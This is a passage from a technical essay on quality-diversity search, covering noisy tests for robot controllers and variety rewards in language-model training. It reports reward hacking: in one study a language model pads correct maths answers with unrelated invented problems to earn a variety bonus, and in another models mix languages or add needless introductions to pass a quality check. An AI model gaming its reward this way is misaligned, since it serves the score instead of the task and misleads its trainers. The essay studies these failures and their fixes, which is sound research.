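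## Robot behaviours that passed by luck

A simulated robot that starts each trial from a slightly different position may score well once and badly in the next nine trials. Searches for robot controllers often test each controller only once to save computing time, so one lucky trial can put a bad controller in the archive. Unlike an exploit, a lucky controller will usually fail a second trial.

### What repeated tests remove

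Suppose 2% of candidates are competent. Competent candidates pass a noisy test 95% of the time, and the others pass 5% of the time. The table tracks 100,000 candidates that must pass every test they take.

| Tests | Competent candidates that pass | Others that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 72% |
| 2 | 1,805 | 245 | 12% |
| 3 | 1,715 | 12 | 0.7% |

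After one test, most passes are false because incompetent candidates are so much more common. Each further test removes 95% of the remaining lucky candidates but only 5% of the competent ones. If only candidates that passed the previous test take the next one, the second round needs 6,800 tests and the third 2,050, which together add 9% to the original 100,000.

Now suppose that 100 of the incompetent candidates are exploits that pass every time. All 100 pass three tests, and their share of the passing candidates rises from 1.5% to 5.5% as candidates that passed by luck drop out.

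The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If every trial begins from the same lucky starting position, a bad controller keeps passing, much as Avida's organisms did while the test chamber always supplied the same numbers. An evolutionary search also gives bad designs many chances to pass. If a bad controller has 50 near-identical offspring, the chance that at least one passes is 92% when there is a single test and 0.6% when it must pass all three of three tests.

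### Luck in MAP-Elites

Most of the evidence on lucky passes comes from MAP-Elites, which has no fixed gate. A candidate must instead outscore a cell's current occupant to replace it. A lucky score therefore gets a controller into a cell and makes it harder for a better one to replace it. Suppose 100 equally good controllers compete for a cell, and the noise in their scores follows a bell curve. On average, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. A new controller that is truly better by one standard deviation then has only about a 1 in 15 chance of beating that score in a single test. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe how this escalates because only a luckier controller can displace a lucky one, which makes the recorded scores unrealistic. A fixed gate doesn't have this problem, because a lucky pass doesn't change the pass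 mark.

Besides inflating scores, noise can distort the behaviour description and make an archive look more varied than it is. In an example from the same paper, a faulty sensor reading makes a robot that walks on four legs appear to use three. No real three-legged gait is as fast, so the misread controller keeps the three-legged cell, and the archive ends up with no three-legged gait.

In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used MAP-Elites to evolve controllers for a simulated one-legged robot, mainly rewarding forward speed. The best controller had a recorded score of 2,648, but when they replayed it, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell. A robot on this benchmark is considered to have learned to walk at a score of 2,500, so a fixed threshold at that level would have passed this controller.

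Each run had tested a million controllers, each only once. To check for luck, Tjanaka and colleagues replayed each controller in the final archives ten times and compared its average score with the recorded one. In all four of their tasks, MAP-Elites did significantly worse on this measure than two algorithms that estimate which changes to a controller will improve it. The hopper's fall could have been one unlucky replay, but this comparison suggests that the scores recorded by MAP-Elites were often too high.

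### A swarm archive that shrank by three quarters

Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, measured false variety. They used MAP-Elites to build a repertoire of controllers for a simulated swarm of drones with three jobs: exploring an area, maintaining a communication network and locating a radio transmitter. Three measurements sorted the controllers into 10,000 cells:

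- the median number of visits to each square of the area;
- the area covered by the largest connected group of drones;
- the variance of the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position.

They evolved repertoires using one, five or ten simulations per controller, then tested every stored controller again and sorted the results into cells.

| | One simulation each | Five each | Ten each |
|---|---|---|---|
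| Behaviours in the original repertoire | 2,937 | 1,957 | 1,841 |
| Left after 20 new simulations each | 823 (28.0%) | 857 (43.8%) | 859 (46.7%) |
| Left after 100 new simulations each | 700 (23.8%) | 724 (37.0%) | 743 (40.4%) |

Fitness rewarded gentle movement, and the program calculated it exactly from the controller's parameters without running a simulation, so noise in the fitness score caused none of this loss. Engebraaten and colleagues think the repertoires shrank mainly because controllers moved to other cells when tested again. Many that had seemed different turned out to belong in the same cell. The 2,237 behaviours that disappeared from the first repertoire were therefore false variety, but the controllers behind them were not necessarily bad.

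The distinction is less clear for someone operating the swarm, though, because the three measurements also show how well the swarm does its three jobs. An operator who picks a controller from a cell with high network coverage may get much lower coverage, so some of the false variety also overstated how well the swarm would perform.

The extra simulations improved the percentage of behaviours that survived retesting much more than the number. Going from one simulation to ten raised the percentage from 23.8% to 40.4%, but the number rose only from 700 to 743. Most of the improvement came from recording fewer false behaviours. The size of repertoires evolved with five simulations varied by about 100 behaviours from run to run, so the increase of 43 may be chance. Engebraaten and colleagues also caution that the retested repertoires could not refill their empty cells, so 700 is not an estimate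 of how many behaviours the swarm can produce.

The small cells probably contributed as well. The search divided network coverage into 100 levels, so a small random change could move a controller into another cell. Wider cells would have recorded fewer false behaviours without more simulations, but they would also have merged some behaviours that really differed.

The swarm results give some support to a version of step 2 of the relocation claim, in which the pressure for variety gathers candidates with lucky measurements. Engebraaten and colleagues ran selected controllers 1,000 times each and found that those at the edge of the repertoire had often reached their rare cells on unusual runs, at the edge of their own range of behaviour. Controllers with highly variable behaviour have an advantage because they get more chances to land in cells that are hard to reach.

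*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) provides a partial control by comparing MAP-Elites with a version that fills the same archive with randomly generated controllers and never breeds from it. In three of four tasks, ordinary MAP-Elites overstated its results more than the random version did, because it kept testing similar controllers until one scored well by luck. For a two-legged walking robot, the MAP-Elites archive was worse than the random one after both were retested. But MAP-Elites rewards high scores as well as new behaviour, so this experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pressure for variety.

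The swarm project had also run into a real exploit. An earlier version measured exploration by the average number of visits per square, and the drones learned to shuttle between two squares. In an area of 100 squares, visiting two squares 50 times each gives the same average as visiting every square once. More simulations would only have confirmed the high score. The researchers fixed the problem by using the median instead, which is zero for the shuttling drones.

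### Choosing what to test again

The simplest remedy is to test every candidate a fixed number of times and use the average. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests. If a search is limited to 1,024 tests per generation and tests each candidate 32 times, it can test only 32 new candidates per generation.

Fixed retesting can also reject useful ancestors. In Flageat and Cully's 2023 experiments, it did worse than plain MAP-Elites at the smallest budget, 256 tests per generation. Their explanation is that early controllers often can't walk reliably but can have descendants that do. Repeated tests filter these controllers out, as the rising gate filtered out robots on the right route through a deceptive maze.

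Adaptive resampling concentrates the tests on promising candidates. In a method by Justesen, Risi and Mouret, a new controller replaces a cell's occupant only if it is still better after as many tests as the occupant has had. Whenever a challenger loses, the search tests the occupant again. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) compared two versions of this method. The first never moved a controller whose behaviour it had misjudged, and it did worse than no remedy. Good controllers stayed in the wrong cells, and the extra tests kept lucky challengers from displacing them. The second moved misjudged controllers and kept up to ten candidates per cell to fill the gaps this left. It did about as well as testing everything 50 times, with fewer tests. But each decision about what to test depends on earlier results, so the method can't make full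 use of hardware that runs thousands of simulations at once.

Deep grids, which Flageat and Cully introduced in the same paper, need no repeat tests. Each cell stores up to 50 controllers. When a cell is full, a new controller replaces one of them at random, even one with a higher score. To choose a parent, the search picks a cell at random and then a controller within it, favouring those with higher scores.

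This works because offspring usually behave like their parents. The offspring of a controller that belongs in a cell tend to land there too, while those of a misplaced controller mostly land elsewhere. Over many generations, reliable controllers fill the cell, and random replacement removes the lucky ones. In effect, a deep grid has no pass mark for entering a cell and relies on the choice of parents to maintain quality.

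Flageat and Cully tested deep grids on a mathematical function, a robot arm and a six-legged robot, adding random noise to both scores and behaviour. Plain MAP-Elites put fewer than 20% of its controllers in the right cells, whereas the deep grid got only about 20% of its cells wrong. The deep grid also produced the most behaviours that survived retesting, and their total quality was the highest. Average quality within each cell was lower, because a deep grid keeps some weaker controllers alongside the best.

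The noise in that experiment was the same for every controller. In a 2023 comparison by Flageat, Huber and colleagues, deep grids were the best method in three of four tasks but struggled with a four-legged robot controlled by a neural network. Retesting the whole archive every generation worked much better for that robot. This method let unreliable new controllers in and checked them later. They say deep grids also do badly when random changes in behaviour are large compared with the size of the cells.

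Flageat and colleagues' own method, Extract-MAP-Elites, uses a quarter of each generation's tests (32 out of 128, for example) to retest controllers already in the archive. The search removes these controllers from their cells, combines the new results with the earlier ones and puts each controller back wherever it now belongs. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, and the highest-ranked are the most likely to be retested. They found that the method did at least as well as the best earlier method in every task and outperformed all earlier methods on the four-legged robot. Adding the same procedure to an existing robot-learning algorithm improved its results in all three tasks without increasing the total number of tests.

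A designer can also repair an archive after the search ends. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Lim and colleagues (2023) altered stored controllers, first to make them more likely to stay in their cells and then to raise their scores. This improved the archives' quality and coverage by at least 50%, but needed about ten times as many tests as the other methods.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies*, instead test 512 slight variations of a controller and move the controller in the direction that improves the results on average. With 32 such searches in parallel, each generation takes about 16,000 tests. The archives were about as reliable as those from testing every controller 32 times. When they also made the individual variations eligible for the archive, many lucky ones got in and reliability fell, although the search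 ran the same tests.

### When more tests leave the choice open

Repeated tests can measure how much a controller's performance varies, but the designer still has to decide how much variation is acceptable. Suppose one controller scores 2,000 in six trials out of ten and falls over in the rest, scoring 0. Another scores 1,100 every time. The first has the higher average, 1,200, so a search that compares averages will keep it. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, argue that neither kind of controller is better in general, and their algorithms let the user specify a preference. If the designer needs a robot that stays upright, rewarding the average misspecifies the objective, because even a perfectly accurate average would favour the controller that often falls.

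*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyses a simple algorithm that keeps one solution at a time and never retests it. The analysis and experiments suggest that even quite strong noise need not slow the algorithm's progress to the best solution. This is reassuring for someone who wants one good solution, but much less so for someone who plans to use a whole archive, where every cell may hold a solution that scored well by luck.

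### Lucky scores in searches with language models

Language models usually give different answers when rerun, so the same problem now affects searches that improve programs built around them. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models to write code. The search scored each combination once, on 25 problems, so one lucky answer added 4 percentage points. Scores on the main benchmark fell by 5–7% when averaged over five new runs, and the combination that did best on retesting did not come from the search run with the highest score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs or making the models' output deterministic. Deterministic output removes the variation between runs, but a combination that happens to suit those 25 problems will still look too good.

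Selected candidates tend to have overstated scores, an effect called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the term to language-model systems that repeatedly modify themselves.

Newer methods also reserve tests for the candidates most likely to win. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) searches for better scaffolds, the code that gives a language model its instructions and tools. After the first ten candidates, its method tests each new one on 60 of 300 tasks. At the end, it compares 30 finalists on more and more tasks, dropping the weaker ones, and picks a winner using all 300. Most of the 60 tasks are the same for every candidate. This makes comparisons fairer, but any quirks of those tasks recur throughout the search.

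### How much of the error is luck?

The share of false passes due to luck depends on how much retesting a search has already done. In the example with 100 exploits, luck accounts for 98% of false passes after one test but only 11% after three. The MAP-Elites experiments mostly resemble the first case. They began with single noisy tests, and retesting removed about three quarters of the swarm's apparent variety.

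These experiments can't show how many exploits remained, because the retests used the same simulators and the same measurements. In 2023, Flageat and Cully ran each stored controller 512 times to estimate its true performance, but a controller that reliably exploited the simulator's physics would have counted as genuine. Deep grids might even help such a controller spread, since they favour behaviour that offspring can reproduce.

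Luck explains far fewer false passes when the tests are exact. Repeating the tests that GenProg's wrong patches or Feldt's aircraft brakes passed would have removed almost none of their false passes.

A designer can estimate how many candidates passed by luck and how many by exploiting the test. The first step is to repeat the original test under fresh random conditions. Most candidates that fail the repeat passed by luck the first time. The designer then gives the survivors a different test of the same ability, which for robots could be a trial on real hardware or in a separately written simulator. Most candidates that fail this second test either exploited the original or suited it unusually well.

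## Language models rewarded for varied answers that pass a quality check

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that score well. This tends to make it give the same answers repeatedly. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way and asked it 100 times to recommend a city, and it named Tokyo 97 times.

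Several research groups have tried to restore variety by also rewarding answers that differ from one another. Most combine this reward with a quality check, so their methods can fail in the same ways as other gated searches.

### Training on groups of answers

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A common method for language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

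1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The program gives each answer a reward.
3. It works out how far each reward is above or below the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. It makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If three of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

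A reward for variety changes the second case. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and three earn a variety bonus of 0.01 while the fourth earns 0.03. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −0.58 and 1.73. Making all the bonuses ten times smaller would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. But in a group where half the answers are wrong, the same difference of 0.02 changes an advantage by only about 0.04. So on questions that the model nearly always gets right, variety controls most of the learning, even if the designer gives it a small weight.

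Most of these methods use embeddings as the behaviour description and measure variety by comparing them. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Unlike novelty search, these methods keep no archive, so an answer only has to differ from the others in its own group, and the same trick can be rewarded round after round.

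The quality check depends on the task. If the task has a known answer, a program can extract the model's final answer and compare it with the correct one. This check is nearly exact, but it ignores the rest of the response. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a story, designers use a reward model, which scores the whole response but only estimates what people would think of it.

### Right answers with unrelated text added

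Chen and colleagues call their method Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). It adds the rewards of k answers to a measure of the whole group's variety:

total = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + α × log det(L)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the answers' rewards, α is the weight on variety, and L is a table of the similarities between answers. The determinant, det(L), is close to 1 when the answers are unrelated and falls to 0 when any two are identical. For two answers with similarity s, it is 1 − s², so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.99.

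The reward uses the determinant because a model can raise the average distance between answers by using just two very different ones. In the city test, a version rewarded for average distance named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times out of 100. The version rewarded for the determinant named 11 cities, though Budapest came up 45 times.

When the only quality reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was for a correct final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The added text made the response look different from the others in its group and didn't affect the answer check.

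DQO has no formal gate, because it adds the quality and variety rewards and so gives wrong answers credit for variety too. It acted like a gate here because the quality reward stops rising once an answer is right, after which the model can gain only from variety. The size of the variety reward also matters. In practice, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each diagonal entry of L, which stops the logarithm from plunging when answers are nearly identical, and credit each answer with its own contribution. For groups of four and α = 1, an answer can then gain at most 0.47 by being different. If a right answer earns 1, the model would lose reward by giving up a right answer for variety, but it can still gain reward by making a right answer look unusual.

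A true gate would not have stopped the padding, because the padded responses did contain right answers. Padding is also the kind of exploit that a search for variety makes worse, because a school problem has few sensible solutions but almost any text can be added after a solution.

The first repair changed the variety measure. Chen and colleagues multiplied the variety reward by the similarity between the response and the question, so that text unrelated to the question would earn less. The model then added text that was superficially related to the question. For example, after correctly answering that a man called Bobby spends five hours a week on lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

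That response gave 5 as its final answer and then 14 for the dog problem. If it earned the reward, the checker must have accepted the first answer and ignored the second. Requiring the response to end with the right answer would have prevented this form of padding, though the model might still have put irrelevant text before the answer.

The second repair replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the entire response. Chen and colleagues report that the padding did not occur with reward models. The reward model judges correctness less exactly than the answer check did, but it covers the part of the response that the language model had been exploiting.

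With the reward model, 76.3% of DQO's single answers on GSM8K were right, compared with 76.8% for training without a variety reward. The chance that at least one of ten answers was right rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, so at least some of the extra variety was useful. These figures can't rule out padding, because an accuracy test doesn't penalise text after the right answer. Chen and colleagues report seeing padding stop, but they give examples rather than counts.

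The reward model also did not prevent quality from falling when variety counted for too much. An answer can gain at most 0.47 by being different when 1 is added to the diagonal of L, and about 2.1 when 0.1 is added. On general instructions, switching from 1 to 0.1 cut the average quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, with α raised to 2, it cut accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. But a large maximum gain did not always lower quality. With α at 5 and the usual 1 on the diagonal, the maximum gain was about 2.3, and accuracy was 77.7%.

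### Credit for correct answers only

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, used a strict gate. In their method, DIVER, an answer earns credit for variety only if it is correct:

reward = 1 + λ × variety if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

λ is the weight on variety, which they reduce as training goes on. They also cap the variety score, so an answer that has reached the cap gains nothing by looking stranger still.

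DIVER measures variety without embeddings. One version uses the overlap in word sequences between answers. The other uses the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group.

Hu and colleagues compared this gate with three other schemes. Giving variety credit to all answers, or only to wrong ones, made responses far longer and severely reduced test accuracy. Adding a length penalty when all answers received credit stopped responses from growing longer, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the gate, which limits credit to correct answers, avoided both problems.

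The ungated schemes probably failed because variety is much easier to produce than a correct solution. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from. A variety bonus then supplies the only differences in reward, and GRPO scales them up even if they are small, so the model learns to write long, unusual, wrong answers. Under DIVER's gate, the same group earns no reward, and the model learns nothing from it.

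The gated version also did well on problems it had not trained on. On six mathematics tests, a model trained with both variety measures averaged 43.1%, compared with 40.7% for a similar method without the variety reward. On three tests of other subjects, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. With 32 attempts per problem, DIVER solved half the problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 6.7 percentage points more than the best competing method.

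Hu and colleagues also had another language model rank responses from DIVER, competing methods and the untrained model on completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency. DIVER's responses ranked first 76.4% of the time. The ranking model should have penalised responses that included unrelated problems, so the kind of padding DQO produced was probably rare.

They argue mathematically that the variety reward cannot change which behaviour is best, but their argument gives no protection against padding. It treats the bonus as the sum of the changes in variety as the model writes each word. These changes cancel except for the variety of the finished answer, which differs from answer to answer, so the more unusual of two correct answers still earns more. The scheme the argument describes, which credited every answer, still failed.

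### Why DQO padded its answers and DIVER did not

DIVER's gate had the same weakness as DQO's answer check, since both tested only whether the final answer was right. Its variety measures could also have rewarded padding. If an answer contains ten formulas that all appear in other answers, its formula score is 0. Adding an unrelated problem with ten new formulas raises the score to 0.5. The ungated runs confirm that the model could earn more variety credit by writing more.

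Other differences between the experiments may explain why DIVER did not exploit this:

- **Difficulty.** Hu and colleagues trained on harder problems, with eight answers in each group instead of four. Groups in which every answer is right were probably rarer, so accuracy controlled more of the learning. For example, if each answer has a 95% chance of being right, all four are right 81% of the time. If the chance is 60%, all eight are right less than 2% of the time.
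- **Genuine variety.** A hard mathematics problem often has several real solutions, so the model could earn credit for variety without leaving the subject. School arithmetic offers fewer.
- **The cap.** If genuine solutions already differ enough to reach the cap, padding adds nothing. This protection works even when all the answers are right, because equal bonuses produce no advantages for GRPO to scale up.

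The quality check explains why accuracy held up in DIVER, but it can't explain the lack of padding on its own, because a padded correct answer would also have passed. The experiments also used different models and variety measures, so they can't separate the causes. A direct test would be to train DIVER on GSM8K, with and without its cap, and count the responses that continue after the answer.

If variety were measured only in the early part of a response, padding the end would earn no reward. Hu and colleagues tried limiting the measure to the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though for a different reason. The shorter limits reduced performance significantly, and measuring the whole response worked best. A fixed limit could therefore prevent this exploit but ignore useful differences later in the solution.

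### A gate based on the original model's answers

Open-ended questions have no right answer to check, so the quality check has to rely on a reward model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that sets a separate pass mark for each question. When researchers asked a model 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades after MoDA training, compared with about 18 before.

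MoDA labels each request with one of six numbered roles, such as "You are role 3". The same model answers under every role and is rewarded when its answers differ. Without a role, the model goes back to giving ordinary single answers.

Before training starts, the original model writes five answers to each question, and a reward model scores them. The pass mark for that question is

τ = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

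where α sets how strict the gate is. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the pass mark is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. Four of the original five answers would pass. The gate therefore asks for an answer that is not much worse than what the model could already do, which is sensible when some questions naturally get higher scores than others.

The pass mark depends heavily on the worst of the five answers. If the lowest score had been −4 instead of 2, the mark would have dropped from 3.5 to −1.9. MoDA calculates the mark once and keeps it, so one answer that happens to score badly can make the quality check easier to pass for that question throughout training.

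The full reward has three parts:

reward = quality reward + 100 × variety (only if the answer passes) + penalties

The quality reward rises with the reward model's score but levels off well above the pass mark. Variety is (1 − s)/2, where s is the answer's similarity to its nearest neighbour among the other five answers. Using the nearest neighbour stops the model from earning credit by splitting its answers into two distant clusters. The penalties apply to answers that are too long, use the wrong language, have faulty formatting or mention the role label.

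MoDA keeps rewarding quality above the gate, but the variety reward outweighs it. If an answer's similarity to its nearest neighbour falls from 0.90 to 0.88, its variety reward rises by one point. If the quality reward has a maximum of 1, that is as much as an answer could gain by going from a bare pass to the best possible score. In practice, MoDA therefore comes close to rewarding only variety once an answer passes the gate.

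### What the gate prevented

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with versions that leave out parts of the reward. The table shows accuracy on seven tests that have checkable answers or instructions, and the average distance between answers to open questions. Distance is 1 minus similarity, so values near 1 mean the answers are almost unrelated.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance between answers |
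|---|---|---|---|
| Roles added, no training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Variety reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus variety, no gate, weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus variety, no gate, weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus variety, no gate, weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with gate, weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

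This is strong evidence that a gate can help. With a weight of 100 on variety, the version without a gate gave almost no right answers when it used the roles, while the gated version got 71.6% right. Without a gate, the designer had to keep the weight low, and even at a weight of 1 the model's answers were less accurate and less varied than MoDA's.

The comparison also counts against the prediction in step 2 of the relocation claim that pressure for variety gathers false passes. MoDA was more accurate on these tests under its roles than the version trained only for quality. The tests have their own scoring rules, so the model could not have passed them just by giving answers that the reward model scores highly. But most of their questions leave little room for variety, so the results are weaker evidence about whether false passes gather among answers to open questions, where variety matters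 most.

Two problems make the smaller differences harder to interpret. The main model had four passes through the training data, while the comparison versions had two. The paper's main results also give MoDA a distance of 0.482 on the same open questions, not 0.257, with the same accuracy of 73.2%, so the MoDA row may combine results from different training runs. Neither problem affects the main conclusion, because the gap between 71.6% and 5.4% is so large.

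Two multiple-choice tests also account for more than four fifths of MoDA's overall gain over the original model. On one of them, TruthfulQA, the original model scored only 22.2% and MoDA scored 57.9%.

NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended creative requests, tests the varied answers more directly. A reward model not used in training scores each answer, and a set of answers scores higher if several distinct, good ones appear early.

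| Model | Distance before MoDA | Distance after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.258 | 0.800 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.312 | 0.392 | 4.80 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.408 | 0.521 | 4.14 | 2.70 |

Quality rose for two models and fell for the two whose answers ended up differing most from one another. One of these was Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. Its answers had become almost unrelated to one another, and quality fell by nearly a third even though the benchmark rewards variety. During training, an answer earned credit for variety only if it passed a quality check, so the check was probably letting through many answers that the second reward model scored poorly. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the second reward model's scores can also be wrong.

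The paper's examples show both outcomes. Asked for a cocktail made with rum, the original model suggested a piña colada three times and a margarita three times, though a margarita normally uses tequila. After MoDA training, it suggested a mojito and five unusual drinks, including "The Midnight Mallard", which had an optional glowing feather as a garnish. Asked for Black's reply to a chess opening, one role gave a move for White instead.

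### Mixed languages and needless introductions

The gate did not remove the need for separate penalties. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the language penalty, quality dropped in some cases because the model mixed languages, but it gives no figure for the drop. The problem was so severe with GLM-4-9B that the researchers raised the penalty's weight far above the 0.1 used for the other models. The text gives the new weight as 100, but the list of settings gives it as 10.

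Mixing languages could increase the reward only if the embedding model rated the answers as different and the reward model still scored them well enough. A sentence and its translation mean the same thing, but an embedding model may place them far apart. The variety measure then wrongly counts them as different answers, and the quality check fails to reject the result. The language penalty is a practical fix because a program can usually detect a text's language.

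GLM-4-9B also began its answers with needless introductions such as "As a model…". Its NoveltyBench score was 2.739, and removing the introductions raised it to 3.302, still well below the original model's 4.14. The introductions therefore accounted for about 40% of the loss.

According to the paper, the introductions appeared because the reward model favours wordy answers and did not penalise introductions. This is plausible, because the variety reward should discourage similar introductions, which make the six roles' answers more alike. It would encourage introductions only if they differed from role to role.

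The variety reward could still have contributed indirectly. Suppose an answer just misses the pass mark and is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour on MoDA's scale. Adding an introduction that slightly raises the reward model's score would get the answer through the gate and add 10 points for variety, but much less than one point for quality. So the fault was probably in the quality measure, while the gate and the variety reward increased the reward for exploiting it.

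Training GLM-4-9B for quality alone and counting the introductions would help separate these causes. If the introductions were just as common, the variety reward would not be the cause. The paper's quality-only comparison used Qwen3-8B, so it can't settle the question.

### Other ways to combine quality and variety

DivPO (Lanchantin et al., 2025), an earlier method often used as a comparison, trains on pairs of answers instead of adding a variety reward. It scores a set of answers, prefers the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and rejects the most ordinary of the low-scoring ones. The score acts as a gate because an unusual answer must score well before the method can prefer it. In the tests in *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62.9% to 66.2% with reasoning off but lowered it from 75.8% to 71.7% with reasoning on. It increased variety on open questions in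 both cases.

DARLING, from Li and colleagues in the same year, multiplies an answer's quality score by the share of other answers in the group that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. A poor answer therefore earns little however unusual it is. Because there is no pass mark, higher quality always raises the reward.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, compared DARLING with a softer version of a gate. Lehman and Stanley are among the paper's authors. The soft gate converts the reward model's score s into a number between 0 and 1:

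gate = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + 5))

A score of −5 gives 0.5, a score of −3 gives 0.88 and a score of 0 gives 0.99. Training multiplies this number by the answer's average distance from the others in its group. Above a score of about 0, almost all further reward comes from variety.

Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method and had a different language model judge the results on NoveltyBench. The soft gate reduced judged quality from 90.5 to 87.5 out of 100 and raised the number of distinct kinds of answer among 64 attempts from 18 to 37. DARLING raised quality to 93.6 but hardly changed variety. When they also rewarded answers for differing from the original model's, quality under the soft gate fell to 77.3.

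With that extra reward, training on 64 answers per question instead of 8 reduced judged quality from 77.3 to 69.1, while the answers moved further from the original model's. The soft gate was the same in both cases. This supports the worry that a gate that works in a short or small search may fail in a more thorough one. However, it isn't a clean test of whether answers exploited the gate, because quality could also have fallen among answers that still deserved to pass.

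Their own method trains a second model to write a short hint for each question and leaves the answering model unchanged. A hint might be to build a story around an object that should not exist in its period. With the extra reward for differing from the original answers, the method scored 85.7 for judged quality and produced 45 distinct kinds of answer. About 23 of these were good enough and different enough from the original answers, compared with 8 for the soft gate. Leaving the answering model unchanged probably limits the damage, because training can affect its answers only through the hints and cannot give it new habits such as padding.

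A strict quality check has worked well where a program can verify both the result and the kind of variety. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, trained models to write programs for planning problems such as finding the shortest delivery route. The model declares one of three strategies: calling a standard solver, writing an exact algorithm or searching for a good approximate solution. A program earns credit for variety only if it runs and its result almost exactly matches the best known value.

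Rarer strategies earn a larger bonus. If eight programs succeed and only one uses an approximate search, that program earns the full bonus of 1, while each of the seven that call a solver earns about 0.06. An obvious way to exploit this would be to call a solver but label the program as something else. Rule-based checks compare the label with the code and deny credit if they don't match.

A smaller bonus rewards programs whose running times differ from those of other successful programs with the same strategy. A model might earn it by adding pointless delays, but Zhang and colleagues report that the bonus did not make programs slow. On four sets of problems, the combined variety reward raised the average success rate from 42.6% to 45.6% with one attempt, and from 58.5% to 62.3% with eight. A false label could add very little variety because there were only three strategies, whereas DQO's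 model could add almost any text.

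## Criteria set by the evolving population itself

In the searches described so far, a designer chose a measurement and a program applied it to each candidate. In the biological model behind Lehman and Stanley's minimal criterion, an organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. It meets this requirement by having offspring, without a separate check, so a false pass seems impossible. Several artificial systems partly imitate this arrangement by making the criterion depend on other members of the population.

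### Reproduction as a pass mark

If true quality means the ability to reproduce, a gate that tests reproduction has no measurement error to exploit. Any gate can be made perfect this way, by defining the aim as whatever the gate already tests. For example, a robot that never moves is a false pass in the open maze only if the designer wanted robots that can navigate.

People usually want more from evolution than reproduction. Tapeworms lost the gut their ancestors had because they can absorb food from their host. They reproduce extremely well, but they would disappoint anyone who hoped evolution would keep producing more capable animals. The Avida organisms that got past Ofria's test chamber also reproduced well, which he was trying to prevent.

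An organism can also reproduce by luck, for instance if no predator happens to find it. But its descendants all face the same test. If each organism in a line has a 50% chance of having one offspring and otherwise has none, the line has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting ten generations. Natural reproduction therefore includes the repeated testing that designers of robot searches have to spend extra trials on.

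In a simulation, the designer still has to decide what an organism must do to reproduce. If a single instruction copied a whole program, a program consisting of only that instruction would meet the criterion. If short programs also copied fastest, programs like this one would soon fill the world. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new things, requires a nontrivial criterion, meaning that an organism has to interact with its world in some way to meet it. The designer judges what counts as nontrivial, and that judgement can be wrong.

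### Planting where the colours match

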